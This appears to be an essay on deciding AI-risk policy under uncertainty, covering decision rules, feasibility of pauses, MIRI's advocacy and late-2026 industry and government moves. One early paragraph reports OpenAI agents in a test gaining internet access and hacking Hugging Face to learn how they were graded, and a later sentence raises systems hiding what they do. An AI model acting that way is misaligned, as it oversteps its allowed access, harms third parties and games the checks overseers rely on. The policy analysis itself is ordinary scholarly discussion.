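Other proposals help in one case and do harm in the other. If AI remains an ordinary technology, releasing powerful models openly prevents a few companies from controlling it and gives defenders better tools, but if someone builds a superintelligence, open release could make it harder to control. Restricting powerful AI to a few organizations has the opposite advantages and drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this conflict and doubt that compromise can resolve it.

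"AI as Normal Technology" says that governments should prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions prove wrong. But it also recommends cautiously promoting open models while preparing to change course, and it accepts that this could backfire if superintelligence arrives. Promoting open models is a bet that AI will remain a normal technology, and though it may be a good bet, it depends on a judgement about how likely superintelligence is. The AI Futures Project complains that this kind of reasoning treats great uncertainty about a danger as certainty that the danger doesn't exist.

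Narayanan and Kapoor have kept most of their position since then. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they advise policymakers to prepare for surprises instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that governments may sometimes restrict an activity before it causes harm. But they want a stronger justification for this, particularly if a less restrictive remedy exists or if the burden falls on people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves.

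Kapoor and Narayanan changed their minds on some points after a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. In the best-known incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the test was graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

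They now call for urgent action against AI-assisted cyberattacks, even though they can't be certain that attackers will gain the advantage. So they don't require a reliable probability before governments act when there is evidence of a specific danger. They still deny that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, and they think the incidents support their expectation that dangerous behaviour will become obvious while the harm is still small. A decision-maker who worries about a takeover could answer that this is less reassuring if later systems learn to hide what they are doing.

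### Choosing without a single probability

Decision theorists have developed rules for people who can't assign probabilities. Suppose that going ahead with AI leads to a loss of 0 if AI is safe and 100 if it causes a catastrophe. A restriction always prevents the catastrophe but leads to a loss of 30 in either case.

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Going ahead could lose 100, while restricting can't lose more than 30, so maximin favours restricting. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse off people are than if they had known the truth and chosen accordingly. If they go ahead and a catastrophe follows, they lose 100 when they could have lost 30, so their regret is 70. If they restrict an AI that would have been safe, their regret is 30, so this rule also favours restricting.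 If the loss from restricting were 60, the maximum regret would be 40 for going ahead and 60 for restricting, so minimax regret would favour going ahead while maximin would still favour restricting.

| Cost of restriction | Option | Loss if AI is safe | Loss if AI is catastrophic | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Proceed | 0 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| 30 | Restrict | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
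| 60 | Proceed | 0 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| 60 | Restrict | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Maximin still restricts, because 60 is less than 100, but minimax regret now proceeds, because 40 is less than 60.

Neither rule uses a probability, but each leads to the same choices here as a particular probability would. Under maximin, a decision-maker accepts any restriction that costs less than 100, as would someone certain that catastrophe will follow. Under minimax regret, they accept any restriction that costs less than 50, as would someone who puts the risk at 50% and applies the threshold formula. Someone who puts the risk at 10% but adopts either rule because they don't trust their estimate will therefore act like someone much more pessimistic.

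Oddly, adding an option nobody would choose can also change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose that, alongside the restriction that loses 60, we add a harsher ban. It would lose 90 if AI is safe, because people would miss its benefits, but only 10 if AI is catastrophic, because there would be no benefits to miss. Going ahead now has a largest regret of 90, because if AI is catastrophic, people lose 100 when they could have lost 10. The ban's largest regret is also 90. The original restriction's is still 60, so the rule now selects it over going ahead, and an activist could bring about this change just by proposing the ban.

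A less extreme approach is to use a range of probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that policymakers ask for more than a single best guess. The summary from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the brief, gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1 in 6, if all the hidden sides are blank, to 4 in 6, if they all have stars. Lohn's method reports both the lower number, called belief, which is the probability that the evidence already supports, and the upper number, called plausibility, which is the highest probability that the evidence allows.

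The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 how to choose with such a range. Under their rule, you calculate each option's expected value for every probability in the range, then pick the option whose worst result is best. Suppose a star would cost you 100 and you could pay 30 to avoid rolling the die. Your worst expected loss from rolling is 67, so under this rule you would pay. The rule becomes ordinary expected value when the range contains only one probability, and it gives the same answers as maximin when the range runs from 0 to 100%.

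In the running example, a decision-maker who includes both authorities' estimates has a range from 0.1% to 95%. The worst expected loss from going ahead is 95, so under this rule they should restrict, whether the restriction costs 30 or 60. A decision-maker who considers only estimates from 1% to 25% reasonable has a worst expected loss of 25 and should go ahead in both cases. As long as the restriction's own cost is known, only the highest estimate matters, so one extreme pessimist can determine the policy.

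One variation averages the worst and best expected losses. If the estimates range from 0.1% to 95%, the average is about 48, which supports a restriction with a loss of 30 but not one with a loss of 60. This gives the optimist some influence, but the decision-maker has to choose how much weight to put on each end and still has to decide who belongs in the set. These decisions are similar to setting weights for a pool of experts, though a range can be easier to defend than an exact number.

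### When restrictions can also end in disaster

Supporters of restrictions often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for inaction, but it doesn't say which measures to take, and a policy still has to be worth its cost. A strong version forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The United Nations came close to this in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, which says that activities should not proceed where their potential adverse effects are not fully understood.

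The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle is paralysing because restrictions carry risks too. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that demands more evidence about a new drug may let patients die waiting for it. A rule against every action that might cause serious harm would therefore forbid both the activity and the restriction. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

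Critics of AI restrictions make the same argument. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, because it could help develop vaccines quickly or deal with asteroids and climate change. Slowing AI could therefore leave people without the tools to survive a different disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor add that limiting AI to a few companies would make many products depend on the same models, so one flaw could affect them all.

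The earlier example changes if AI might also prevent some other catastrophe. Suppose again that the restriction causes a loss of 30, but that the other catastrophe would cause a total loss of 100 if people had restricted AI.

| | AI causes a catastrophe | AI is safe and no other disaster threatens | AI is safe and would prevent another catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict | 30 | 30 | 100 |

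The worst outcome is now 100 for both options, so maximin can't choose between them. If the loss from the restriction is added to the loss from the catastrophe, the worst outcome of restricting is 130, and maximin favours going ahead. It would do so even if AI had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing one. Minimax regret also switches to going ahead, because the largest regret from restricting is now 100, compared with 70 from going ahead. Both rules depend on which outcomes are possible, regardless of how likely they are, so thinking of one more possible disaster can reverse the result.

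A decision-maker who can't trust any single probability does better to use a range, which can be rough and still separate a likely disaster from a remote one. Suppose they think that going ahead has a 1–20% chance of catastrophe, that restricting AI has a 0.1–2% chance of one, and that a catastrophe would be a loss of 100. The worst expected loss from going ahead is then 20. If the restriction itself causes a loss of 5, its worst expected loss is about 7, so they should restrict. If it causes a loss of 30, its worst expected loss is about 32, so they should go ahead.

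The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower use of maximin, based on conditions that John Rawls proposed. People should use it only when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and risk an unacceptable outcome if they choose another option. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined disasters. Whether AI meets these conditions depends partly on values. Someone content with life as it is may give up AI's benefits easily, but a patient with a fatal illness might care about little else. Applying the conditions also requires a rough judgement of probability, because someone has to decide which threats are realistic.

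### Ignoring speculative catastrophes

Most people follow the simpler rule that Alexander described and wait for firmer evidence. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) takes this approach. It notes that experts have no consensus that extinction is likely and that recent incidents had ordinary causes, and it recommends testing, audits and disclosure of dangerous capabilities. It does take unlikely risks seriously, but a lack of consensus can't show that a risk is small, because experts who disagree about whether it is 1% or 20% also lack a consensus.

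Alexander's two examples, overpopulation and COVID, show that this rule of thumb can prevent harm but can also cause it. The forced sterilisations were bad, but he thinks a worldwide response on the scale the warnings seemed to justify would have been far worse. In early 2020, while COVID was still mostly in China, the same scepticism led commentators to dismiss the danger as speculative, which left the United States unprepared.

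On 3 March 2020, during the dispute over COVID, the economist Tyler Cowen divided people into "growthers", who extrapolated from the rapid spread in Wuhan, and "base-raters", who noted that the world seldom changes very quickly. He wasn't sure who was right, though he was becoming more worried. AI Futures Project compares people who dismiss AI risk as speculative to the base-raters. The comparison is limited because the growthers could count infections and deaths from the disease they feared, while people who worry about AI can measure its growing abilities but have no takeovers to count.

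Each example also supports a less sweeping lesson than "wait" or "act". Alexander thinks people were wrong to respond to the population warnings with violence and coercion, but not wrong to prepare for an apparent danger. Suppose people face 20 warnings, each with a 5% chance of being right, so that on average one disaster is real and would cause a loss of 100. Drastic measures would prevent that loss but cost 10 per warning, or 200 in total, which is twice what they save. Preparations that prevent half the loss would save 50 and cost 1 per warning, or 20 in total. People should therefore prepare for all 20 dangers but take drastic measures against none. If the real disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, however, drastic measures would be worth their cost too.

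The rule of thumb is therefore weakest where the potential loss is greatest and where waiting would make a later response impossible. It also depends on a reference class, the record of past warnings. Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that nothing in the past is similar enough to AI can't also treat the failure of earlier doomsday predictions as strong evidence that the one about AI will fail.

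Alexander admits that people may apply the rule selectively. He imagines a sceptic telling him that he learned about AI in his twenties, when everyone needs a cause, and that he now ignores falling sperm counts because a second cause would be inconvenient. Decision-makers can check for this by asking what they would do about a different danger with the same evidence and stakes.

### Pascal's mugging

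Some people dismiss all arguments from small chances of extinction as Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment by Yudkowsky that Bostrom later developed. In it, a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. You don't believe the stranger, but you can't give the threat a probability of exactly zero. However small your estimate, the stranger can name a number of victims so large that paying seems to have a higher expected value. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar worry with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God.

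The comparison doesn't fit estimates of several per cent. A 3% chance that eight billion people will die amounts to 240 million expected deaths, without counting anyone not yet born. People routinely insure themselves against less likely losses. Many current estimates are much higher. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast as they can. These estimates may be wrong, but someone who rejects them has to argue that the true risk is much smaller.

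Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic policies if the figure were well founded, so their main objection is to the evidence behind it. The comparison with Pascal's mugging is fairer when someone believes the risk is one in a billion but supports a worldwide ban because trillions of people might live in the future. It can also apply to a person whose actions have almost no chance of changing the outcome, however large the risk is. It applies much less to a government that could lower the risk from 10% to 9%.

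## How should feasibility weigh against precaution?

A worldwide ban on frontier AI could prevent a catastrophe and still be a poor thing to campaign for, because governments may never agree to it. How much infeasibility should count against a policy depends on whether governments are likely to refuse to adopt it, fail to enforce it, or enforce it and find that it removes little of the risk.

Suppose a ban has a 10% chance of adoption, and governments that adopt it have a 50% chance of enforcing it. It then has a 5% chance of taking effect, and if it does, it removes 80% of the risk. A modest rule, perhaps a duty to publish safety reports, has a 50% chance of adoption, is easy to enforce and removes 10% of the risk. For the decision-maker who puts the risk at 10%, trying for each policy lowers it by

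ban: 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 percentage points

rule: 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points.

For the pessimist at 95%, the reductions are 3.8 points for the ban and 4.75 for the rule. The rule's reduction is larger at any level of risk, because both reductions grow in proportion to the risk. A high p(doom) alone is therefore not a reason for campaigners to pursue the ban instead of the rule.

They could make it by showing that the rule hardly works. The rule and the ban are equally good if the rule removes 8% of the risk. If it removes only 1%, it saves the decision-maker 0.05 points, an eighth of what the ban saves.

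This calculation assumes that a failed ban does no harm. But if some countries secretly broke the treaty, the least careful developers might take the lead. The ban in the example has a 5% chance of being adopted but not enforced. If that outcome raised the decision-maker's estimate of the risk from 10% to 18%, the expected harm would be 0.4 points, which cancels the whole benefit. The pessimist's estimate is already 95% and can rise by only 5 points, so the expected harm is at most 0.25 points, compared with a benefit of 3.8. This may be one reason pessimists are more willing to gamble on drastic measures.

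### How doubts affect the threshold

The size of the risk matters more once the policies have costs. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, the ban costs 30 and the rule costs 0.5. Countries that obey a ban bear its cost even if others cheat, so assume that a policy has its full cost whenever governments adopt it. The table shows the expected net gain from pursuing each policy.

| Policy | Optimist (0.1%) | Decision-maker (10%) | Pessimist (95%) |
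|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | −3.00 | −2.60 | +0.80 |
| Rule that removes 10% of the risk | −0.25 | +0.25 | +4.50 |
| Rule that removes 1% of the risk | −0.25 | −0.20 | +0.23 |

If the rule removes 10% of the risk, the decision-maker should support it and oppose the ban. The pessimist gains from either policy, but more from the rule. If the rule removes only 1% of the risk, the pessimist should rank the ban first and the decision-maker should want neither policy.

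Campaigning has a cost too. Write a for the chance of adoption, n for the chance of enforcement after adoption, e for the share of the risk that the policy removes, C for the cost of the policy and K for the cost of campaigning. If L is the loss from a catastrophe and p its probability, trying is worthwhile when

a × (n × e × p × L − C) > K,

which gives a threshold of

p > (C + K/a) / (n × e × L).

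Doubts about whether a policy will be enforced or will work raise the threshold for supporting it. For example, a ban that costs 5 and removes 80% of the risk has a threshold of 6.25% if governments are certain to enforce it and campaigning costs nothing. If they have only a 50% chance of enforcing it, the threshold rises to 12.5%, and the decision-maker who puts the risk at 10% should stop supporting it.

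The chance of adoption, a, matters only because campaigning has a cost, K. If K is zero, a drops out of the formula. A voter answering a poll about a ban therefore has no reason to oppose it merely because it is unlikely to pass, since a ban that never passes does no harm. A funder does have to consider the chance of adoption. If campaigning for the well-enforced ban costs 0.1, the threshold is 7.5% when the chance of adoption is 10%, but 18.75% when it is 1%. K should include the value of whatever else the funder could have achieved with the money.

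Low feasibility can also make a disagreement about values less important. One view is that people should slow AI down only if each year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 percentage point. A commenter in a forum debate, who expects large benefits from delay, argued that even this view would justify far more than governments are likely to do. It could support waiting about ten years before building vastly superhuman AI, and meanwhile using controlled AIs no more capable than top human experts. It would also support enormous spending on safety. The commenter guessed the world has only about a 7% chance of coming near such a response.

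The commenter admits that this view would rule out the very long pauses MIRI often discusses. But most feasible measures are much smaller. In Bostrom's timing model, the best delay varies widely with a person's values, but people who disagree about it may still want the same next step if governments are unlikely to go as far as any of them would like.

### Alexander's estimates for a pause

Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, estimates most of the quantities in this calculation. His p(doom) is 20%. He thinks that if the United States decided it wanted a pause and immediately opened talks with China, there would be a 15% chance of a well-designed agreement that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. He gives a 40% chance of reaching such an agreement at some time before the "point of no return", when people could no longer stop a hostile AI.

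He has in mind a pause that is closer to a slowdown than a complete stop. Each country would monitor the other's data centres, and both would limit training to an agreed rate so that researchers could test each generation of AI thoroughly. He thinks this could gain 20 to 50 years. He is less hopeful about a complete stop, because advancing technology would eventually let small groups that neither country controls race ahead.

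The 15% is Alexander's estimate for the case where the US government is willing, which he calls a crazy hypothetical under the Trump administration. The 40% also covers the case where it is never willing. He must therefore expect later talks to succeed far more often than talks held now. If the United States seeks a pause in 60% of futures, two-thirds of those attempts would have to succeed for the overall chance to reach 40%. He mentions two things that could make the difference: a government more favourable to a pause, and a warning shot, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. He gives a warning shot a 50% chance.

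Alexander keeps his p(doom) at 20% despite a 40% chance of a pause, rather than lowering it to 12%. This is partly because he thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that were safer anyway. Slow progress and early warnings make both a pause and successful safety research more likely.

An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 5% risk and a 70% chance of a pause, and the other with a 35% risk and a 10% chance. The average risk is 20% and the average chance of a pause is 40%, as in Alexander's estimates. Even if a pause removed all the risk, the expected reduction would be

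0.5 × 0.7 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 35 = 3.5 percentage points,

less than half of the 8 points that the simple calculation gives. A decision-maker should therefore ask how feasible a policy is in the worlds where it is most needed.

Alexander's other reason is that a pause mostly postpones the danger. He thinks his p(doom) would be a few points above 20% without any pause, and that the possibility of one brings it a few points below 20%. He rounds both to 20%, and admits he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

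A long pause also gives other disasters more time to happen. Alexander invents rough figures for a 30-year pause: a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through some kind of social decline. These total about 15%, which he notes is almost as high as his estimate for AI.

On these numbers, a 30-year pause would have to lower the risk from AI from 20% to below about 7% to improve humanity's overall chance of survival. A five-year pause would only have to lower it to below about 18%, if the other dangers are spread evenly over the 30 years. This comparison somewhat understates the case for a pause, because some of those other disasters could also happen if AI development continued.

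Alexander supports a pause despite these dangers. He thinks it might also reduce the risk of lesser catastrophes such as dictatorship, and that it might not last 30 years. He calls shorter pauses of about five years "no-brainers". He also estimates that p(doom) would be 20 points lower with an excellent safety team that had years to work and plenty of computing power than with a mediocre team in a hurry, which helps to explain his confidence. If five extra years achieved even a fifth of that difference, they would lower the risk by 4 points, about twice what a five-year pause needs.

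He worries more about a badly designed pause, which might let China or another country overtake those that had stopped, or let computing power accumulate so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. It might also calm public fears without slowing AI much. Even so, he has concluded that additional activism for a pause now does more good than harm, except when it comes from some of the existing groups.

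### Infeasible demands

Critics argue that ambitious demands will fail and waste effort, or that they might succeed and do harm. These two objections are easy to confuse.

Collier reports that mainstream safety organisations think governments can't carry out Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed limits on AI chips, and that the limits would wreck the world economy if they did. They also think MIRI dismisses valuable work in favour of such policies. Infeasibility lowers the chance that the limits will be adopted or enforced, while economic damage raises their cost, so finding a way to enforce them would answer only the feasibility objection.

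Infeasible demands can also damage related work by people who never made them. MacAskill recalls trying to persuade a potential donor to start funding AI safety. The donor took AI takeover seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but thought that "AI safety" meant stopping AI, believed that would never happen, and was annoyed to keep hearing about it. MacAskill attributes this largely to an article by Yudkowsky, but that is a guess, and this is only one conversation.

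Matthew Barnett developed the other objection in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He gave a 10–50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end. He was unsure whether a brief pause would help, but thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good.

A pause meant to be temporary can easily last. Germany suspended part of its nuclear industry for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a complete withdrawal from nuclear power. Barnett expects something similar if governments require proof that an AI is safe before they lift a pause. He doubts that researchers could supply this proof within decades, because people fear that an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination.

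He also expects enforcement to become harder every year. Countries already fail to eliminate tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban could gain far more than a tax haven does. Computing power has halved in price roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban on better hardware made computing power ten times as expensive, the same trend would cancel the increase within about a decade. Better methods also reduce the amount of computing power needed. By one estimate, the amount required for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. If that continued for ten years, the amount would fall by a factor of about 10,000.

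Barnett concludes that governments would need something like a global police state to maintain a ban for more than a few decades. He says readers can take this as a reason to expect a ban to fail or as a measure of how bad a successful one would be, but he thinks it counts against campaigning for a ban either way. He prefers measures such as licences for powerful AI systems and compulsory liability insurance for AI companies.

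One commenter replied that people and governments would abandon a pause long before they accepted a global police state. On this view, Barnett's argument shows that a pause would probably end, which is much less alarming. The commenter also thought that most of the benefit of campaigning for an indefinite pause comes from other results, such as a shorter pause. Barnett objected that people shouldn't campaign for something bad in the hope of failing and getting something else. The commenter denied that an indefinite pause would be bad, but maintained that asking for a bad policy can sometimes have good effects.

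Barnett's rule is safer when campaigners can't control what happens to their demand. In the earlier example, the decision-maker would lose more from the ban than they gained. If they campaign for it as a bargaining position and unexpectedly win, they will make things worse. This objection doesn't apply to the pessimist, who would be glad to get the ban.

### Asking for the impossible to make it possible

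Advocates of blunt demands reply that a policy's chance of adoption depends partly on what people ask for. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI argues that politicians normally make laws by bargaining, which would reduce an AI law to an ineffective compromise. It expects strong enough laws only if politicians come to believe that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

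MIRI therefore sees little value in gradually shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians consider acceptable. "We want to shatter it," MIRI writes. Many other organisations already take the pragmatic approach, and MIRI believes that some of their staff privately agree with it. It sees a need for an organisation that openly states the frightening version of the message, and it accepts that some people may stop listening.

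Even a small effect on the chances of a ban could justify this approach. Suppose that demands for a ban make legislators suspicious of every AI law, so the modest rule's chance of adoption falls from 50% to 45%. If the risk is 10%, this lowers the expected risk reduction by 0.05 percentage points. The campaign would offset this if it raised the ban's chance of taking effect from 5% to just over 5.6%. But nobody can measure such a small change, so campaigners can easily convince themselves that it happened.

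Soares discusses a case like this, California's SB 1047, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). The bill would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand rules that could prevent it. Legislators weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the advice had been wrong and that a slightly weaker bill might have succeeded.

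Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He noticed that politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance talked about AI as a normal industry, and about rules as a burden that would help China or the largest companies. They hadn't understood that the danger was extinction, and he thinks the modest request was part of the reason. He suspects that listeners notice the mismatch when people who say they expect everyone to die ask for annual reports, and become distrustful.

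He concedes that the bill's failure fitted both explanations, so it couldn't settle the dispute. His better evidence is the response to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Before publication, they approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The friend who had worked on the bill was surprised by the endorsements, but was still unsure whether bluntness would have helped in 2023.

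This is evidence that serious people will listen to a blunt warning, but only weak evidence that they would vote for a ban. Endorsing a book is much easier than supporting a law that restricts a major industry. By Soares's own account, most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who had praised the book privately was willing to do so in public.

MIRI also asks for something that doesn't require governments to agree to a ban yet. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call it an "Off Switch", meaning the technical systems, laws and institutions that would let countries monitor dangerous AI development and stop it if they decided to. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the critic of indefinite pauses.) Barnett and Scher want governments to build it before they have the political will to use it. They argue that it should appeal even to people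 who doubt that AI will escape control, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other threats.

The hardest part to agree on would be using the switch. Barnett and Scher compare a coordinated halt with three alternatives: a US government project to develop advanced AI first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. They rate the risk of losing control as lowest under a halt, but they also say a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. Light regulation is the easiest to implement, but they rate its risks of lost control and misuse as high.

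Building the capacity to halt mainly improves the chance of enforcement. Suppose it raises that chance from 50% to 80% in the earlier example. The ban's chance of taking effect then rises from 5% to 8%, even if adoption is no more likely. The risk threshold for supporting a ban that costs 5 falls from 12.5% to 7.8%, so the decision-maker who estimates the risk at 10% should now support it. Someone who opposes a ban because nobody could enforce it therefore has a reason to support work on enforcement, unless the monitoring is too costly or too easy to abuse.

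### What makes a policy infeasible

People use "infeasible" both for things that can't happen and for things that probably won't. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, separate these with two tests, one that rules outcomes out and one that compares how feasible they are. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, explains the account in more detail. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, make an outcome impossible, while soft constraints, such as institutions, culture and economic conditions, only make it less likely.

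Most obstacles to an AI treaty are soft, meaning they can change. Silva gives the example of a person who knows no Portuguese and can't speak it fluently today but could learn to by studying. Similarly, governments could make a later ban enforceable by building a monitoring system now. But Matthew Barnett argues that cheaper training could eventually make enforcement almost impossible. Political support for a ban may therefore grow while enforcing it becomes impractical.

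On this account, other people's unwillingness is a soft constraint, but one's own isn't. A British prime minister has to consider whether the US president would sign a treaty, but the president can't call the treaty infeasible merely because he doesn't want to sign it. Silva applies the same reasoning to a senator who could vote for a health bill but might lose the next election. The senator can still cast the vote, so the risk of losing office is a reason against it but doesn't affect its feasibility.

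The philosopher David Wiens objects that money, time and political will are limited, so two goals may each be achievable but not both together. Silva answers that people can first assess each goal separately and then decide which combination to pursue. The second step matters most for a campaign with ten staff, because an Off Switch and a law on safety reports might each be feasible, but perhaps not both with so few people.

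A related puzzle is what people should do if they expect to act badly later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the debate to work on utilitarianism in the 1960s and credits its standard example to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith. In Smith's example, a student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agreed and wrote the review, the student would get a first-rate job. If the professor declined, someone else would give mediocre comments and the student would get a second-rate job. But after agreeing, the professor would never write the review, and the student would get no job.

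Possibilists think the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing the professor can do, while actualists think the professor should decline, because of what would happen if the professor agreed. An actualist would also oppose an AI treaty that governments could keep but would break, if a broken treaty is worse than none.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended actualism in 1986, in a paper quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009). They accepted both that the professor ought to say no and that the professor ought to say yes and then write the review. These claims sound contradictory because nobody can do both, but the professor ought to say no only because the professor wouldn't write the review after saying yes. That reason would no longer hold if the professor did say yes and write it. A second passage, quoted in *The Stakes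 of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), adds that the right set of options depends on which question one is asking.

Part of the dispute between MIRI and its critics comes from asking different questions. MIRI mainly asks what governments should do, and the answer can be a ban even if they are unlikely to adopt one. Someone deciding which bill to support next month has to take other people's likely behaviour as given. That person can consistently believe that the world should halt AI and that supporting a reporting law is the best use of the month.

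Real decision-makers seldom know what anyone will do later. *Probabilism* proposes a position between actualism and possibilism for an open future, in which there is no settled fact about what someone will choose. The feasibility calculation works in much the same way. Suppose a first-rate review is worth 100, a second-rate one 60 and no review 0. The professor should then agree if the chance of writing the review is above 60%. For a treaty, the corresponding chance is that it will be enforced.

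The theory of the second best, developed by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, raises a further problem. If people can't meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, meeting as many of the others as possible may make things worse. Lipsey's *A Critique of Ng’s Third-Best Theory* (2012) summarises the result as showing that the effect of a policy change varies with its context. It rejects Ng's argument that governments that can't meet all the ideal conditions should generally meet them one at a time. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem beyond economics to the choice of moral and political principles.

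For AI, this means that half of an ideal policy isn't necessarily a step in the right direction. Suppose the risk is 10% without a ban, 2% with a worldwide ban and 12% if only the United States stops, because less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. A campaign has a 10% chance of achieving the worldwide ban and a 30% chance of achieving only the American one. Its expected benefit is

0.1 × 8 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.2 percentage points,

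a quarter of what it would be if partial success did no harm. With a 40% chance of the American ban alone, the benefit would be zero. The theory gives no general advice for or against compromise, so a decision-maker has to examine each likely partial result.

### What changed in late 2026

When Alexander published his estimates in June 2026, few of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown openly supported one. In September, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of a leading AI company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express describes in detail in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Independent evaluators would work inside each leading company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on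 the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman supported his call for a slowdown and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

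Governments were much less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". These responses should lower estimates of how soon the two countries will agree to a pause. But Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, so Xi's response doesn't show how China would respond to an offer of equal limits. Alexander's main reason for hope was that China is behind and would gain from any delay, but it wouldn't gain from one designed to keep it behind.

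On 29 September, Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have its own team check its internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee of independent directors responsible for fixing problems.

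The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or which standards they should use, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Its text allows that governments might later turn its steps into law. Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

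Because of the accord, the doubt about modest rules is now mostly about whether they will be enforced, rather than whether they will be adopted. Suppose the accord would remove 10% of the risk if the companies kept to it, and there is a 50% chance that they will when it becomes expensive. It would then lower a 10% risk by an expected 0.5 percentage points, the same as the modest rule in the first example. But these six companies have already accepted audits in principle, so campaigners would do more good by working on who appoints the auditors and what happens when a company fails an audit.

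It is harder to judge whether the accord makes stronger measures more or less likely. Auditors with real access could provide some of the monitoring that a later halt would need. But a weak agreement could convince the public that the problem is under control, as Alexander fears a weak pause would. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went beyond voluntary commitments and proposed principles for legislation.

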